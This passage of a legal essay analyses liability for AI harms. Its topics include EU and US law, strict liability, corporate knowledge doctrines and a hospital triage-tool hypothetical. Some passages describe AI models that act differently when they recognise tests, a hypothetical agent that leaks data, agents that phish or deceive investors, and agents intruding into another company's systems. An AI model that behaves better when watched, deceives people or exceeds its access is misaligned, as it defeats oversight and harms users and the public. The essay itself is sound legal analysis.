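- explain its role within thirty days of an adverse decision;
- offer human review of that decision where commercially reasonable; and
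- keep records for three years.

Deployers have no general duty to look for problems. *Colorado Legislature Again Amends Landmark AI Law* (2026), by the privacy group EPIC, objects that the legislature removed important safety and testing requirements.

Only the attorney general can enforce these duties. A deployer normally gets sixty days to cure a violation, but the attorney general need not allow this if the violation was knowing or repeated. Actual knowledge therefore affects the consequences even though the duties do not depend on it. The law largely exempts the hospital because it is a health-care provider subject to federal privacy rules, and it largely exempts medical devices that the Food and Drug Administration oversees. But complying with the law is no defence to other claims, so a patient's family could still sue for negligence.

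The EU's AI Act requires deployers to notice more. Article 26, in the European Commission's text, requires a deployer to monitor a high-risk system, suspend it when there is reason to consider it a risk, and keep its automatic logs for at least six months, as far as the deployer controls them. A deployer that suspends a system must also inform the authorities and either the provider or the distributor. But the deployer monitors the system "on the basis of the instructions for use", so a clinic may comply without counting misses if its instructions do not mention counting them.

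The threshold for suspending use could also be too low. EU product-safety law defines a product that presents a risk as one whose dangers go beyond what is reasonable and acceptable for its purpose, so a single miss should not be enough. But a deployer must suspend use if it has reason to consider that the system *may* be such a product. Suppose two reports of misses arrive in three months and leave the chance of the bad case at about 5.5%. On average, the tool would then miss about fifteen emergencies a year. If nurses without it would miss twenty, suspending it would harm more patients than it helped unless the chance of the bad case exceeded about 11%. Adding human review or running the evaluation would be a better response to weak evidence.

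The European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) postponed these duties to December 2027 for the uses listed in Annex III of the Act, which include emergency patient triage, and to August 2028 for AI in regulated products such as medical devices. A private hospital that installs a tool before the relevant date may escape the duties indefinitely, because they apply to systems already in use only if the design later changes significantly. Systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 in any case. The regulation also lets deployers process sensitive personal data where strictly necessary to check systems for bias, but it specifies that they have no obligation to check.

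### Criminal negligence

Ordinary negligence is not normally enough for a serious crime. The Model Penal Code requires a gross deviation from reasonable care, and English law has a similar rule for manslaughter. In *R v Adomako* (1994), an anaesthetist failed for several minutes to notice that the tube supplying his patient with oxygen had come loose, and the patient died. The House of Lords upheld his conviction. It left juries to decide whether a defendant's conduct was "so bad in all the circumstances" that it amounted to a crime, which gives a deployer little guidance in advance. For companies, the Corporate Manslaughter and Corporate Homicide Act 2007 requires conduct "far below what can reasonably be expected", and the way senior managers ran the company's activities must have been a substantial part of the failure.

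A later English case makes it hard to convict an individual for failing to test. Honey Rose, an optometrist, did not properly examine the back of a boy's eyes during a routine appointment in 2012. Doing so would have revealed signs of the fluid on his brain that killed him five months later. A jury convicted her of manslaughter, but the Court of Appeal quashed the conviction in *R v Rose* (2017). It held that a conviction required a risk of death that would have been serious and obvious to a reasonable optometrist who knew what Rose knew at the time, not what she would have known if she had examined him properly. Under *Rose*, a prosecutor who charged a manager with manslaughter could not rely on what the hospital's evaluation would have revealed, although the family could do so in a civil case.

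But criminal negligence could cover too much if foreseeable harm were enough for liability. Anyone who puts thousands of self-driving cars on the road can foresee that one will eventually kill somebody. *If Robots Cause Harm, Who Is to Blame?* (Gless, Silverman and Weigend, 2016) therefore argues that operators should be criminally liable only if they neglect reasonable measures to control the risks. This would protect a hospital from criminal liability if it had evaluated its triage tool and monitored the results, even though it could foresee that the tool would miss someone.

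The Law Commission and its Scottish counterpart proposed a different solution in 2022, which Parliament adopted in the Automated Vehicles Act 2024. The person in the driving seat is generally immune from prosecution for how an authorized car drives itself. The company responsible for the car commits an offence if it gives the regulator false safety information or withholds required information, and the offence is more serious if this leads to death or serious injury. A jury does not have to decide how far the company's engineering fell below a reasonable standard. But the offence depends on a regulator that demands safety information before authorizing a vehicle, and British employers need no such authorization to screen job applicants with AI.

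## The view that knowledge need not be proved

To win a negligence suit, a family must identify a reasonable precaution that the hospital failed to take and show that the precaution would have saved the patient. Some lawyers would not require victims to prove this. In civil law, they would make certain companies pay for the harm their systems do, however careful the companies were. In criminal law, they would convict a company whose system does serious harm unless the company proves that it took reasonable precautions.

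### Frontier AI as an abnormally dangerous activity

If rubble from a blasting site hits a passer-by, the blasting company must compensate her even if it took every reasonable precaution. American courts apply this form of strict liability to "abnormally dangerous" activities, which are uncommon and put other people at great risk even when everyone is careful. In *Your AI Breaks It?*, Gabriel Weil, a law professor at Touro University, argues that courts should extend it to the development of frontier AI, the most capable general-purpose systems. Nobody yet knows how to make such systems reliably safe, so a developer could follow every established practice and still release a model that helps someone shut down a city's power grid. Sometimes the responsible decision would be to delay a release until safeguards improve.

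Weil thinks negligence is too narrow a test to encourage developers to wait. If an SUV driver hits a pedestrian, the court asks whether he was drunk, texting or speeding. It does not ask whether he needed such a heavy vehicle, or whether the trip was worth the risk to other people. Weil expects courts in AI cases to likewise ask whether a company used the standard safety techniques, but not whether it should have deployed the system at all. In *Tort law can play an important role in mitigating AI risk*, he adds that under current American law, refraining from building or deploying a system does not count as a precaution the company should have taken. Strict liability would also make the company pay for harm resulting from its decision to build or deploy the system.

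This is more convincing for frontier developers than for ordinary deployers. A jury could easily ask whether the hospital should have adopted its triage tool, because having nurses do the work is an obvious alternative.

Weil also worries about victims who have no dealings with the company. Customers who dislike a system's risks can go elsewhere, but strangers can't. In *The Case for AI Liability* (2025), he imagines a user who tells an AI agent to start a profitable internet business. The agent sends phishing emails, steals people's identities and hides what it has done. The victims may be unable to prove that anyone was careless. Under Rhode Island's Senate Bill 358, which Weil helped design, the developer would have to pay if

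- the agent's conduct would be a civil wrong if a human did it; and
- neither the user nor any company that had adapted the model intended the conduct or could reasonably have foreseen it.

Under this bill, what a deployer should have foreseen would still matter, mainly in deciding whether victims could seek compensation from the deployer or the developer.

The hospital would probably fall outside Weil's proposal. The doctrine covers activities that create a "foreseeable and highly significant risk of physical harm" even when everyone takes reasonable care. Using a tool that misses half as many emergencies as nurses do is unlikely to meet that test, and even in the bad case human review catches most of the misses. An AI company that runs its most powerful model on its own servers is much more likely to meet it. In *Advanced AI Is Ultrahazardous. Let's Treat It That Way*, Porcaro (2026) proposes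 extending the doctrine to users of advanced models, so that a victim could recover full damages from either the user or the company hosting the model.

Courts may not accept these arguments. In Axios' *Making companies liable could rein in runaway AI*, the law professor Ryan Calo says that courts are unlikely to impose strict liability on AI makers under current law, at least if they see AI as socially useful. Plaintiffs would then have to prove negligence in how a company tested, released, monitored or safeguarded its system. Van der Merwe, Ramakrishnan and Anderljung (2024) add in *Tort Law and Frontier AI Governance* that courts weigh an activity's social value among other factors, rarely expand the list of abnormally dangerous activities, and usually refuse to apply the doctrine to manufacturers whose dangerous products have left their control. Porcaro concedes that the doctrine developed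 around physical harm, so it might not cover stolen data.

Calo is probably right about the courts, but his doubt does not show that the rule would be bad. Weil also does not depend on judges to introduce it. In *Tort Law Should Be the Centerpiece of AI Governance* (2024), he prefers legislation, partly because it would let companies know the rule before anyone was hurt.

### Useful systems and harms too large to pay for

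Weil argues that strict liability would discourage a system only when its risks exceed its benefits. This is true if the company collects the benefits, but the triage tool's benefits go mostly to patients. In the probable case, the tool misses ten patients and the nurses miss twenty, five of them through carelessness. Suppose the hospital must pay for all of the tool's misses but only for the nurses' careless ones. Adopting the tool would then raise its damages from $1 million to $2 million a year.

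The problem arises because the rule is stricter for software than for people. If the hospital had to pay for every missed emergency, whether a person or the software missed it, adopting the tool would cut its bill from $4 million to $2 million. Weil proposes that the state subsidize activities that benefit outsiders. A subsidy of just over $1 million a year would be enough for the hospital, but a legislature would struggle to set the right amount for every useful system.

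Strict liability, like negligence, deters too little when the harm could be catastrophic. A company worth $10 billion loses everything whether it owes $20 billion or $1 trillion, so the threat of damages gives it no extra reason to prevent the larger harm. Weil would require developers to carry liability insurance, with more coverage for systems with more dangerous capabilities, so that no system could run until an insurer agreed to cover it. But van der Merwe and colleagues point out that insurers usually cap what they will pay and may be unwilling to cover such uncertain risks at all.

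His other remedy is to charge companies for near misses. In his example, an AI system running a clinical trial tricks and pressures 100 people into taking part, and each suffers $100,000 of harm. The jury also finds that deploying the system carried a 0.2% chance of a catastrophe costing $1 trillion. That risk has an expected cost of $2 billion, so each of the 100 participants would receive $20 million in punitive damages on top of compensation.

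Punitive damages now require malice or recklessness, and Weil would abolish that requirement in such cases. The defendant's state of mind would then affect neither compensation nor punishment. The award in his example is 200 times the compensation, and he acknowledges that courts are reluctant to approve high multiples. The scheme also depends on having enough near misses. If a thousand occur for every catastrophe, the award in each has to cover only a thousandth of the catastrophe's cost, but if only ten occur, each award has to cover a tenth, which may be more than the company can pay.

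### Defective products in the European Union

European legislators have adopted strict liability for a different class of cases. *Directive (EU) 2024/2853 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2024), usually called the Product Liability Directive, applies to products that companies place on the market or put into service after 8 December 2026. In May, the EU corrected that date from 9 December. A 1985 directive still governs older products. Member states must write the new rules into national law by 9 December, but Lanphear, Speier and Vandenberghe (2026), lawyers at Reed Smith, reported in September that only Hungary, Croatia and Lithuania had finished.

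The directive treats software as a product, including software that customers use over the internet. A product is defective if it lacks the safety that a person is entitled to expect or that the law requires. Courts must consider its foreseeable uses, its ability to keep learning and, if its purpose is to prevent damage, any failure to do so. Under the directive's explanatory recitals (European Union, *Directive of the European Parliament and of the Council*, 2024), a manufacturer cannot make a defective product safe by listing everything that might go wrong. If it designs a product that can develop unexpected behaviour, it remains liable for the harm that behaviour causes.

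Only natural persons can claim under the directive, and only for death, injury, damage to property that they do not use exclusively for work, or the loss of non-professional data. A job applicant rejected by a biased screening tool therefore has no claim under it.

A hospital that merely buys a tool and uses it is not liable under the directive either. But a deployer counts as a manufacturer if it

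- develops the system for its own use;
- has someone else design or make the system, or presents itself as the manufacturer by putting its own name on it; or
- substantially modifies the system outside the original manufacturer's control and then supplies it or puts it into service.

Retraining a purchased tool on the hospital's own records might be a substantial modification. Unless product-safety rules set another threshold, it is one if it changes the tool's performance, purpose or type in a way the developer's risk assessment did not foresee, and also creates or increases a danger. An AI company that uses its own model internally in the EU is a manufacturer under the first of these rules. The AI Act is less clear about internal deployment.

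The injured person must prove the defect, the damage and the causal link between them, but the directive makes all three easier to prove. Once she has presented enough evidence to make her claim plausible, the court can order the defendant to disclose relevant evidence, as far as this is necessary and proportionate. The defendant may have to compile new documents from its records. The court must presume a defect if the defendant fails to disclose the evidence, if the damage resulted from an obvious malfunction, or if the product breaches mandatory safety rules meant to prevent that kind of harm, for example by lacking legally required logging.

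Another presumption, particularly well suited to AI, applies when technical complexity makes proof excessively difficult. The claimant then need only show that a defect, or its causal role, is likely, and does not have to explain how the system works. Lanphear and colleagues note that Finland and Sweden have left the word "excessive" out of their draft laws, which may make this presumption easier to obtain. The defendant can rebut any of these presumptions.

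One of the defences does depend on knowledge. A manufacturer escapes liability if it proves that the state of scientific and technical knowledge did not allow anyone to discover the defect. The standard is the most advanced knowledge accessible, not what the manufacturer knew. This is harsher than negligence, because a small firm gets no allowance for being unable to afford a test that a research hospital could run. The relevant period also lasts as long as the manufacturer can update the product, so a defect that nobody could have found at launch may become discoverable within it. Member states may restrict the defence in some circumstances, and Finland excludes it altogether.

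Suppose the hospital built its triage tool itself. In the bad case, the tool misses five times as many emergencies as nurses would, so it is probably defective. Testing it on old records would have revealed this, so the defence fails whether or not the hospital did so. In the probable case, the tool misses half as many emergencies as nurses would, and a court could well find that it is as safe as patients are entitled to expect. The families of the ten patients it misses each year would then get nothing, unless they persuaded the court to treat the tool like a smoke alarm that failed to go off.

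### Officers convicted without proof of what they knew

Criminal law usually requires a guilty mind, but American law makes an exception for some food and drug offences. Joseph Dotterweich was president and general manager of a Buffalo company that bought drugs, repackaged them and shipped them under its own labels. At least twice, the manufacturers' labels were wrong, according to Quimbee's case brief *United States v. Dotterweich*. The jury convicted Dotterweich, but not the company, of shipping misbranded or adulterated drugs.

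The U.S. Supreme Court upheld his conviction in 1943. It held that laws of this type do not require "awareness of some wrongdoing" and put the risk on a person "standing in responsible relation to a public danger". According to a summary by the United Nations Office on Drugs and Crime (UNODC), one reason was that Congress had meant to "enlarge and stiffen the penal net", and letting off every officer who did not own the business would have defeated that purpose.

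In *United States v. Park* (1975), Chief Justice Warren Burger applied the rule to John Park, the president of Acme Markets, a supermarket chain whose Baltimore warehouse was insanitary. Park said he had left sanitation to "dependable subordinates". The trial judge told the jurors that they could convict Park even if he had not taken part personally, but only if he had "a responsible relationship to the issue". They convicted him, an appeals court reversed the conviction, and the Supreme Court reinstated it. An officer has a defence if he was powerless to prevent the violation.

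Park is a poor example of an innocent officer. The Food and Drug Administration had written to him in 1970 about similar conditions in Philadelphia, where largely the same people were responsible for sanitation, and it wrote to him again in January 1972. Under the *Čelebići* standard for commanders, he had reason to know. But the rule does not require such warnings. If a legislature extended it to AI, a court could convict a hospital's chief executive over missed emergencies she had never heard of, provided she had the authority to prevent them.

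### From failing to prevent fraud to failing to prevent AI harm

Britain applies a similar idea to organisations. Since 1 September 2025, a large organisation has been guilty of an offence if an employee, agent or other "associated person" commits one of several listed frauds intending to benefit the organisation or, in some cases, its clients. The Home Office's official guidance, *Economic Crime and Corporate Transparency Act 2023* (2024), explains that prosecutors need not show that directors or senior managers ordered the fraud or knew about it. An organisation is large if it meets at least two of three criteria: more than 250 employees, more than £36 million in turnover and more than £18 million in assets. A convicted organisation can be fined, but the offence does not make individual managers liable.

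The organisation has a defence if it proves, on the balance of probabilities, that it had reasonable procedures to prevent fraud or that it was reasonable to have none. Under the guidance, failing to conduct even a risk assessment will "rarely" be reasonable. An organisation that decides against a precaution should record the decision and who made it.

The offence does not fit AI well because a person has to commit the fraud. In the Law Commission's example, a system learns to deceive investors while nobody reads its messages, so there may be no such person. The offence also does not cover a missed emergency, because that is not fraud.

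Slabe (2026), in *Make AI Companies Criminally Liable for Preventable Harm*, proposes a new offence to fill this gap, prompted by the intrusion of OpenAI's agents into Hugging Face's systems. The prosecution would have to prove two elements:

1. the conduct of an AI system caused harm above a threshold set by statute, whatever the system "knew" or "intended"; and
2. the defendant developed and deployed the system, including by using it internally.

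The company would avoid conviction by proving that it took reasonable precautions and exercised due diligence to prevent the system from causing such harm or materially assisting or encouraging it.

Slabe prefers this to a proposal by Mihailis Diamantis, who would treat an AI system's acts as those of the company that controls and benefits from it, much as American law treats an employee's acts. Under that approach, the company's safeguards would be irrelevant to its guilt, and prosecutors would still have to infer a guilty mind from patterns of harmful conduct. Slabe's proposed offence requires neither a guilty mind nor an underlying crime. He also wants criminal law to do what damages can't, such as condemn a company publicly, withdraw a model or put the company on probation with a supervised compliance programme.

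### The hospital on trial

Slabe's second element seems to exclude a hospital that only bought its tool, so suppose again that the hospital built the tool and is in the bad case. In one version, the hospital tested the tool, found the problem and introduced human review, but a patient died because a competent reviewer also missed her condition. In the other, the hospital never tested the tool, and a patient died after it missed her condition.

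| Rule | Tested and added review | Never tested |
|---|---|---|
| Strict liability for dangerous activities, if extended to triage tools | Pays | Pays |
| Product Liability Directive | Probably pays | Probably pays |
| Slabe's offence, if the death exceeds the threshold | Probably acquitted | Probably convicted |
| Negligence | Probably does not pay | Probably pays |

The last two rows match because a defence of reasonable precautions brings back the question of what the hospital should have known. Whether its precautions were reasonable depends partly on which dangers it could have discovered, and at what cost. Slabe accepts this and describes his proposal as in substance "a negligence offense with the onus of persuasion reversed". He rejects strict criminal liability because convicting a company that had done everything right would weaken the condemnation that a conviction is meant to express,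 and could deter useful innovation.

Reversing the burden of proof still makes a considerable difference. Suppose the jurors think it 60% likely that the hospital was careless. In an ordinary prosecution they would have to acquit, because 60% is far short of proof beyond reasonable doubt. Under Slabe's offence they would have to convict, although they think there is a 40% chance that the hospital took proper care. Slabe would put the burden on the company because it has the evidence. That is a good reason to make the company produce its records, but a weaker reason to convict it when the records don't settle whether it took proper care. A fine on a public hospital may also fall partly on its patients, and the Home Office guidance reminds courts to consider the effect of fines on public services.

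The offence also goes further than negligence when testing would not have prevented the harm. If the hospital was in the probable case and never tested, a negligence claim fails because testing would have made no difference. Slabe's elements do not require prosecutors to prove that the missing precaution would have prevented the harm, so the hospital could still be guilty of failing to prevent the death.

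## When a company counts as knowing of an AI risk

Suppose the hospital's managers have read the evaluation and know how often the triage tool fails, but not which patients it will fail. Courts have to decide whether this general knowledge counts as knowing of the harm. They must also decide whose knowledge counts as the company's, because one person may have read the evaluation while another kept the tool in use, or nobody may have read it. Every liability standard except strict liability depends on the answers.

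### Ten patients whom nobody can name

In the probable case, the triage tool misses about ten emergencies a year. The chance of a year without any miss is about 1 in 22,000, so managers who know the rate can be practically certain that the tool will miss somebody. The Model Penal Code treats awareness of practical certainty as knowledge, and a knowing killing is murder. On a literal reading, hospital managers who expect some of the missed patients to die would be murderers, as would railway executives who know that their trains will hit a few people at level crossings every year.

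Courts do not read the law this way. The law professor Kenneth Simons tried to explain why in *Statistical Knowledge Deconstructed* (2012). He distinguishes statistical knowledge, which is knowing that an activity repeated many times will almost certainly harm someone, from individualized knowledge, such as that of a driver who sees a pedestrian ahead and drives into her. Simons argues that acting with individualized knowledge is normally far more culpable, and that doing more of an acceptable activity should not by itself make it a grave wrong.

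The small clinic uses the same tool on 2,000 patients a year, so it expects one miss every five years and is never practically certain of a miss in the coming year. Fifty such clinics together expect as many misses as the hospital. If near-certainty were enough for murder, merging the clinics would make their managers guilty of murder, even though each patient would face the same 1-in-10,000 risk.

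The American Law Institute's *Restatement (Third) of Torts*, an influential summary of American accident law, has a similar limit. A defendant who is substantially certain that harm will follow normally counts as intending it, but a comment in the *Restatement* would confine this rule to harm to a particular victim, or to someone in a small group within a localized area. The comment doesn't specify how small the group must be. Suppose a manager learns on a Saturday evening that a fault is making the tool mark every patient as able to wait, and she leaves the tool on until morning. She doesn't know the patients' names, but she knows they will all be in the same waiting room that night, so her knowledge is much closer to the driver's than to the railway executive's.

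Statistical knowledge still matters when it falls short of this standard. A manager who knows the system's miss rate is aware of a risk, and may be reckless if taking that risk is unjustifiable. In the likely case, the risk is easy to justify because nurses would miss more than the system does.

A cheap remedy can remove the justification for accepting a risk. Suppose an evaluation shows that eight of the ten annual misses occur among 2,000 elderly patients with diabetes, which can mask the pain of a heart attack. At $30 per patient, human review of only that group would cost $60,000 a year and prevent about seven misses, or $1.4 million of harm. Managers who refuse to fund the reviews still don't know which patients the tool will miss, but they have a poor excuse for not preventing those misses. A plaintiff seeking punitive damages would also have a much stronger case.

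The position also changes if the hospital disclosed a rate lower than the true one. If managers tell patients that the tool misses one emergency in 10,000 after reading a test that found one in 1,000, they know that statement is false. A claim for fraud does not require them to know which patient will be harmed. The hospital also cannot easily argue that patients accepted the risk, because they agreed to a risk only a tenth as large.

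### One target in ten

A disputed military case involves much higher error rates. In April 2024 the journalist Yuval Abraham, citing six Israeli intelligence officers, reported in +972 Magazine that the Lavender system had marked up to 37,000 Palestinians as suspected militants. The officers said the army checked a random sample of several hundred of these people by hand, found that Lavender had identified 90% of them correctly, and then allowed much wider use of its output. One officer said he spent about twenty seconds on each target, mostly to confirm that the target was a man. The Israeli military denied using an AI system to identify militants. It described Lavender as a database for cross-referencing intelligence and said analysts had to verify targets independently.

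The 10% figure is uncertain even if the officers' account is accurate. With a sample of 300, for example, the true error rate could lie between 7% and 13%. The figure also counts only people whom the system wrongly linked to armed groups, not bystanders killed in strikes on people it identified correctly. Multiplying it by 37,000 gives 3,700 wrongly marked people, not 3,700 wrongful deaths, because the army did not attack everyone on the list.

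Suppose an officer approves a strike knowing that the system is wrong about one person in ten. Unlike the hospital's managers, he knows whom he is about to harm, but he is not certain that this person is a civilian. A commander who approves a hundred such strikes can be almost sure that at least one target is a civilian, since the chance that all hundred identifications are right is about 1 in 38,000. On Simons's reasoning, adding up the strikes should not by itself mean that the commander knowingly killed civilians. But a one-in-ten risk to an identified person is a thousand times the risk that a patient faces from the triage tool in the probable case, and it is very hard to justify if a few more minutes of checking would have reduced it. Article 57 of Additional Protocol I requires attackers to do everything feasible to verify their targets. Israel has not ratified the protocol, but the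 ICRC considers this rule binding on all states.

If the reported figures are right, the officer's state of mind was therefore closer to recklessness than to knowledge. This distinction could decide a prosecution, because the Rome Statute normally requires awareness that a consequence "will occur in the ordinary course of events".

### What a test result can establish

Managers usually learn about an error rate from an evaluation, which is only evidence of the true rate. Suppose the hospital runs the triage tool on 10,000 old records and finds five misses, more than the probable case would normally produce but fewer than the bad case would. The managers should then raise their estimate of the chance of the bad case from 5% to about 39%. They ought to test further, but they don't yet know that the tool is dangerous. With four misses, the chance would be only about 6%. The test has only about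 a 2% chance of finding four or five misses, and finding ten would leave little doubt. Even then, the test would establish only how that version of the tool performed on those records.

AI agents that work from written instructions can often tell a test from real use, unlike a tool that sorts emergency department patients into two groups. *Stress Testing Deliberative Alignment for Anti-Scheming Training* (2025), by researchers at OpenAI and Apollo Research, an AI evaluation organisation, studied covert actions such as withholding relevant information from a user. It found evidence that models took fewer of these actions *because* they recognized that they were being tested. The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, by an expert group led by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, warned that models had become more likely to distinguish tests from real use, which could let dangerous capabilities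 go unnoticed before deployment.

An agent's ability to recognize tests weakens good results more than bad ones. Suppose the hospital wants an agent to handle its correspondence, and managers think there is a 5% chance that it would leak patient data under pressure. In a convincing test, a leaky agent leaks nine times in ten and a safe one never does, so passing reduces the chance that the agent is leaky to about 0.5%. If a leaky agent often recognizes the test and leaks only twice in ten, passing reduces that chance only to about 4%.

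A manager who honestly trusts a good test result does not know that the agent leaks information. Whether she *should have* known depends on whether her trust was reasonable. If the transcripts show the agent remarking that the scenario looks artificial, a careful manager would repeat the test in more realistic conditions or monitor the agent after deployment. A bad result isn't conclusive either, since an agent may treat an implausible scenario as a game, but she should at least investigate it.

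### One employee or many

A company can know something in law only if a rule attributes somebody's knowledge to it. Under *respondeat superior*, the American doctrine that makes employers answerable for their employees, the company knows what its employees know. Diamantis (2019), in *Functional Corporate Knowledge*, explains that most federal appeals courts require prosecutors to find a single employee with all the knowledge needed for conviction. Britain and Canada have traditionally been stricter. According to Petrin (2026), in *AI Accountability from the Outside In*, a company there is directly liable only for the wrongs of officials or bodies that count as its "directing mind", though it may be vicariously liable for those of junior staff. (Britain relaxed this rule for economic crimes in December 2023, so that a senior manager's offence can also be the company's.)

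The single-employee rule works badly in the hospital's case. A triage nurse may know that the tool told a patient to wait, while a doctor on the ward knows that the patient had a heart attack. Neither knows that the same thing has happened nine other times this month. Under the rule, the hospital doesn't know how often the tool fails, although its staff collectively have every fact needed to work it out.

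The best-known case on combining such facts is the First Circuit's *United States v. Bank of New England, N.A.* (1987). Federal law required banks to report cash withdrawals of more than $10,000. On 31 occasions, a customer, James McDonough, handed a teller two to four cheques at once, each for less than $10,000, and left with more than $10,000 in cash. The bank filed no reports until May 1985, shortly after it received a grand jury subpoena. The jury convicted the bank of 31 willful violations but acquitted McDonough and two former head tellers.

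In *United States v. Bank of New England, N.A.*, the trial judge told the jurors that they could add up what the employees knew, so if one employee knew one part of the reporting requirement and another knew a second part, the bank knew both. The appeals court upheld the convictions. LexPlug's brief of the case gives two alternative grounds for finding that a company acted willfully: its employees' collective knowledge, or its "flagrant organizational indifference" to its legal obligations.

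The alternative ground makes the case weaker authority for collective knowledge than its reputation suggests, because that kind of indifference is blameworthy even without adding together what different employees knew. Hagemann and Grinstein (1997), whom Diamantis cites, found that only a few courts had even alluded to the collective knowledge rule. In *United States v. Science Applications International Corp.* (2010), the federal appeals court in Washington, D.C., rejected the rule for claims that a contractor had knowingly defrauded the government. The court objected that jurors could find a company guilty of knowing fraud by combining what several employees knew, even if none of them had any idea that anything was wrong.

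Diamantis argues that the collective knowledge doctrine confuses information with knowledge. Someone handed $1.61, $2.37 and $0.96 has all the information they need to tell whether they hold five dollars, but they don't know that they have only $4.94 until they add it up. The single-employee rule lets a company avoid knowledge by spreading information thinly among its employees, while the collective knowledge doctrine lets prosecutors charge a company with knowing misconduct when it was merely careless with information. His NYU blog post *Getting Comfortable with Collective Knowledge* describes the two extremes as drawing none of the possible inferences from employees' combined knowledge, or all of them.

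*Toward More Efficient Corporate Knowledge* (CLS Blue Sky Blog, 2018) proposes using effort and obviousness to decide which inferences to draw about what a company knows. *Effort* is what it would cost that particular company to build an information system that put one sufficiently senior employee in a position to know a fact. *Obviousness* depends on what comparable companies do with the same information. The case for treating the company as knowing a fact is stronger when the fact takes less effort to discover and would be more obvious to the company's peers.

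A clerk at the hospital could match the tool's decisions with patients' diagnoses in a week, so the effort is small. If most hospitals do such matching, this one would probably count as knowing the tool's miss rate. That result is sensible, but the obviousness test is close to negligence, because it depends on what the hospital could easily have found out and what others in the industry do. The test is a good way to decide whether the hospital should pay compensation. It is harder to accept if a statute criminalizes only *knowing* conduct, because a company could then commit the crime although nobody there knew or even suspected the truth. The test is also lenient towards an industry in which every firm ignores its data.

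Petrin, a professor of corporate governance at York University in Toronto, is more favourable to aggregation. He points to American decisions on "collective scienter", which combine the acts or states of mind of several people and attribute them to the company. He thinks this approach suits AI because courts could ask whether the enterprise as a whole failed to meet an objective standard of care. But that is a negligence standard, so his approach does little to help prove knowledge.

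### Unread logs and automated alerts

Collective knowledge usually means the combined knowledge of employees, so strictly it doesn't cover a log that no employee has read. AI systems produce many such logs. Suppose the hospital has three kinds of record. The raw logs show every decision the tool has made, but nobody has compared them with diagnoses. An automated alert in a shared inbox warns that suspected misses have risen fivefold. An AI assistant that manages the inbox has read a second alert, rated it unimportant and archived it.

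| Record | Single-employee rule | Diamantis's test | *Čelebići* standard for commanders |
|---|---|---|---|
| Raw logs | Not known | Depends on the cost of matching and on other hospitals' practice | Probably no reason to know |
| Unopened alert | Not known | Probably known | Reason to know |
| Alert archived by the assistant | Not known | Probably known | Reason to know |

The alert differs from the raw logs because somebody's software has already done the sum. A manager would need only to open it, and information that puts a commander on notice need not have been read either. American commercial law has a useful rule here. Under section 1-202 of the Uniform Commercial Code, which governs matters such as sales and bank payments, an organisation has notice of a fact from the time the information would have reached the right person if the organisation had exercised due diligence. Due diligence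 means having reasonable routines for passing on important information and reasonably following them. If courts applied this rule to AI, the unopened alert would count against a hospital that let alerts pile up, but perhaps not against one whose well-run system lost a single message. (The Code distinguishes notice from knowledge, so the rule would not help a prosecutor who had to prove that the hospital actually knew.)

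It is harder to decide whether a hospital knew of a risk when the alert was one of thousands. If the software sends 500 warnings a day and 499 are false, opening them all takes a lot of staff time, and a manager who opens one learns very little. A court should then ask why the hospital kept such a useless alarm, rather than assume it knew what every warning meant.

AI is also reducing the work of reading such records. *Operationalising Extended Cognition* proposes measuring a company's knowledge of a fact by how easily its systems can retrieve the answer and how reliable the answer has proved to be. On this approach, a hospital whose records assistant can give an accurate miss rate in ten seconds already knows the rate in a useful sense, while a hospital that would need three analysts for a month does not. The aim is to give courts "measurable and justiciable audit artefacts". But a good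 enough assistant makes nearly every fact in a company's files easy to retrieve if somebody thinks to ask. If ease of retrieval were enough to establish knowledge, the company would know almost everything in its files, which is the extreme that Diamantis wanted to avoid. A court would also need to consider whether anything should have prompted the company to ask.

### Software as part of the company's mind

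When software acts without any employee's involvement, there is no human state of mind at that moment to attribute to the company. The Singapore Court of Appeal faced this problem in *Quoine Pte Ltd v B2C2 Ltd* (2020). Quoine ran a cryptocurrency exchange on which B2C2 traded automatically. In April 2017 a fault at Quoine cut off the exchange's price data, and B2C2's program sold ether for about ten bitcoin each, roughly 250 times the market rate. A B2C2 director had written ten bitcoin into the program as a default price for times when market data was lacking. Quoine reversed the trades the next day, and B2C2 sued. Quoine argued that the contracts were void because the buyers had traded by mistake and B2C2 knew it.

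Nobody at B2C2 knew of the trades as they happened. The majority held that because the program was deterministic, always producing the same output from the same input, the court should look at what its programmer knew from the time he wrote it until the contracts were made. He did not know that buyers would trade at 250 times the market price by mistake, so B2C2 won. Lord Mance, a former British judge sitting on the court, dissented. He would have asked what an honest and reasonable trader would have thought on learning of the trades, and he considered the mistake obvious at that price.

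The majority's approach suits fixed rules better than today's AI agents. In the Law Commission's example of a system that learns to deceive investors, the programmer may never have imagined the false statements, so examining his state of mind would reveal no knowledge of them. The approach is still useful for choices a deployer makes when setting up a system. If a hospital manager lowers the triage tool's sensitivity to reduce false alarms, knowing that the tool will miss more emergencies, the hospital knows of that risk even though no human reviews the later decisions.

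Diamantis would go further. He argues on the Oxford Law Blogs (2019) that if a company uses algorithms in place of employees, courts should attribute to it the same mental states as to a company whose employees behaved in the same way. He predicts that automation will increasingly shield companies from liability, since an algorithm is not an employee and has no legally recognized state of mind. For example, a bank's trading algorithm might trade on inside information without any human at the bank knowing. In *The Extended Corporate Mind*, he draws on a philosophical thesis that minds can extend beyond the brain to aids such as calculators and address files. Slabe prefers his own proposed offence to the employee-style liability that Diamantis sets out in *Employed Algorithms* (2022).

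Parity would make a clear difference for the trading algorithm, because a human trader who made the same trades would probably have known what she was doing. It would make little difference for the triage tool. A nurse who tells a patient with an unrecognized heart attack to wait does not know that he is in danger, so treating the tool like a nurse would not give the hospital guilty knowledge. Most AI errors are of this kind. Parity matters more for an agent that records in its working notes that a statement is false and then sends the statement to an investor. Even then, a court would need evidence that the notes reflected how the agent reached its decision, because a model's written reasoning can be misleading.

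In *Operational Agency*, Mukherjee and Chang (2026) also want courts to examine how the system works, but mainly as evidence about the people behind it. They treat a system's pursuit of goals as a proxy for intent, its ability to predict outcomes as a proxy for foresight, and its safety features as a proxy for the standard of care. They then use a causal diagram to connect the system's conduct to the choices of developers, deployers and users, so the court can divide responsibility among them. They call this a "permeable legal fiction" because the court looks through the AI to the humans instead of treating it as a legal person.

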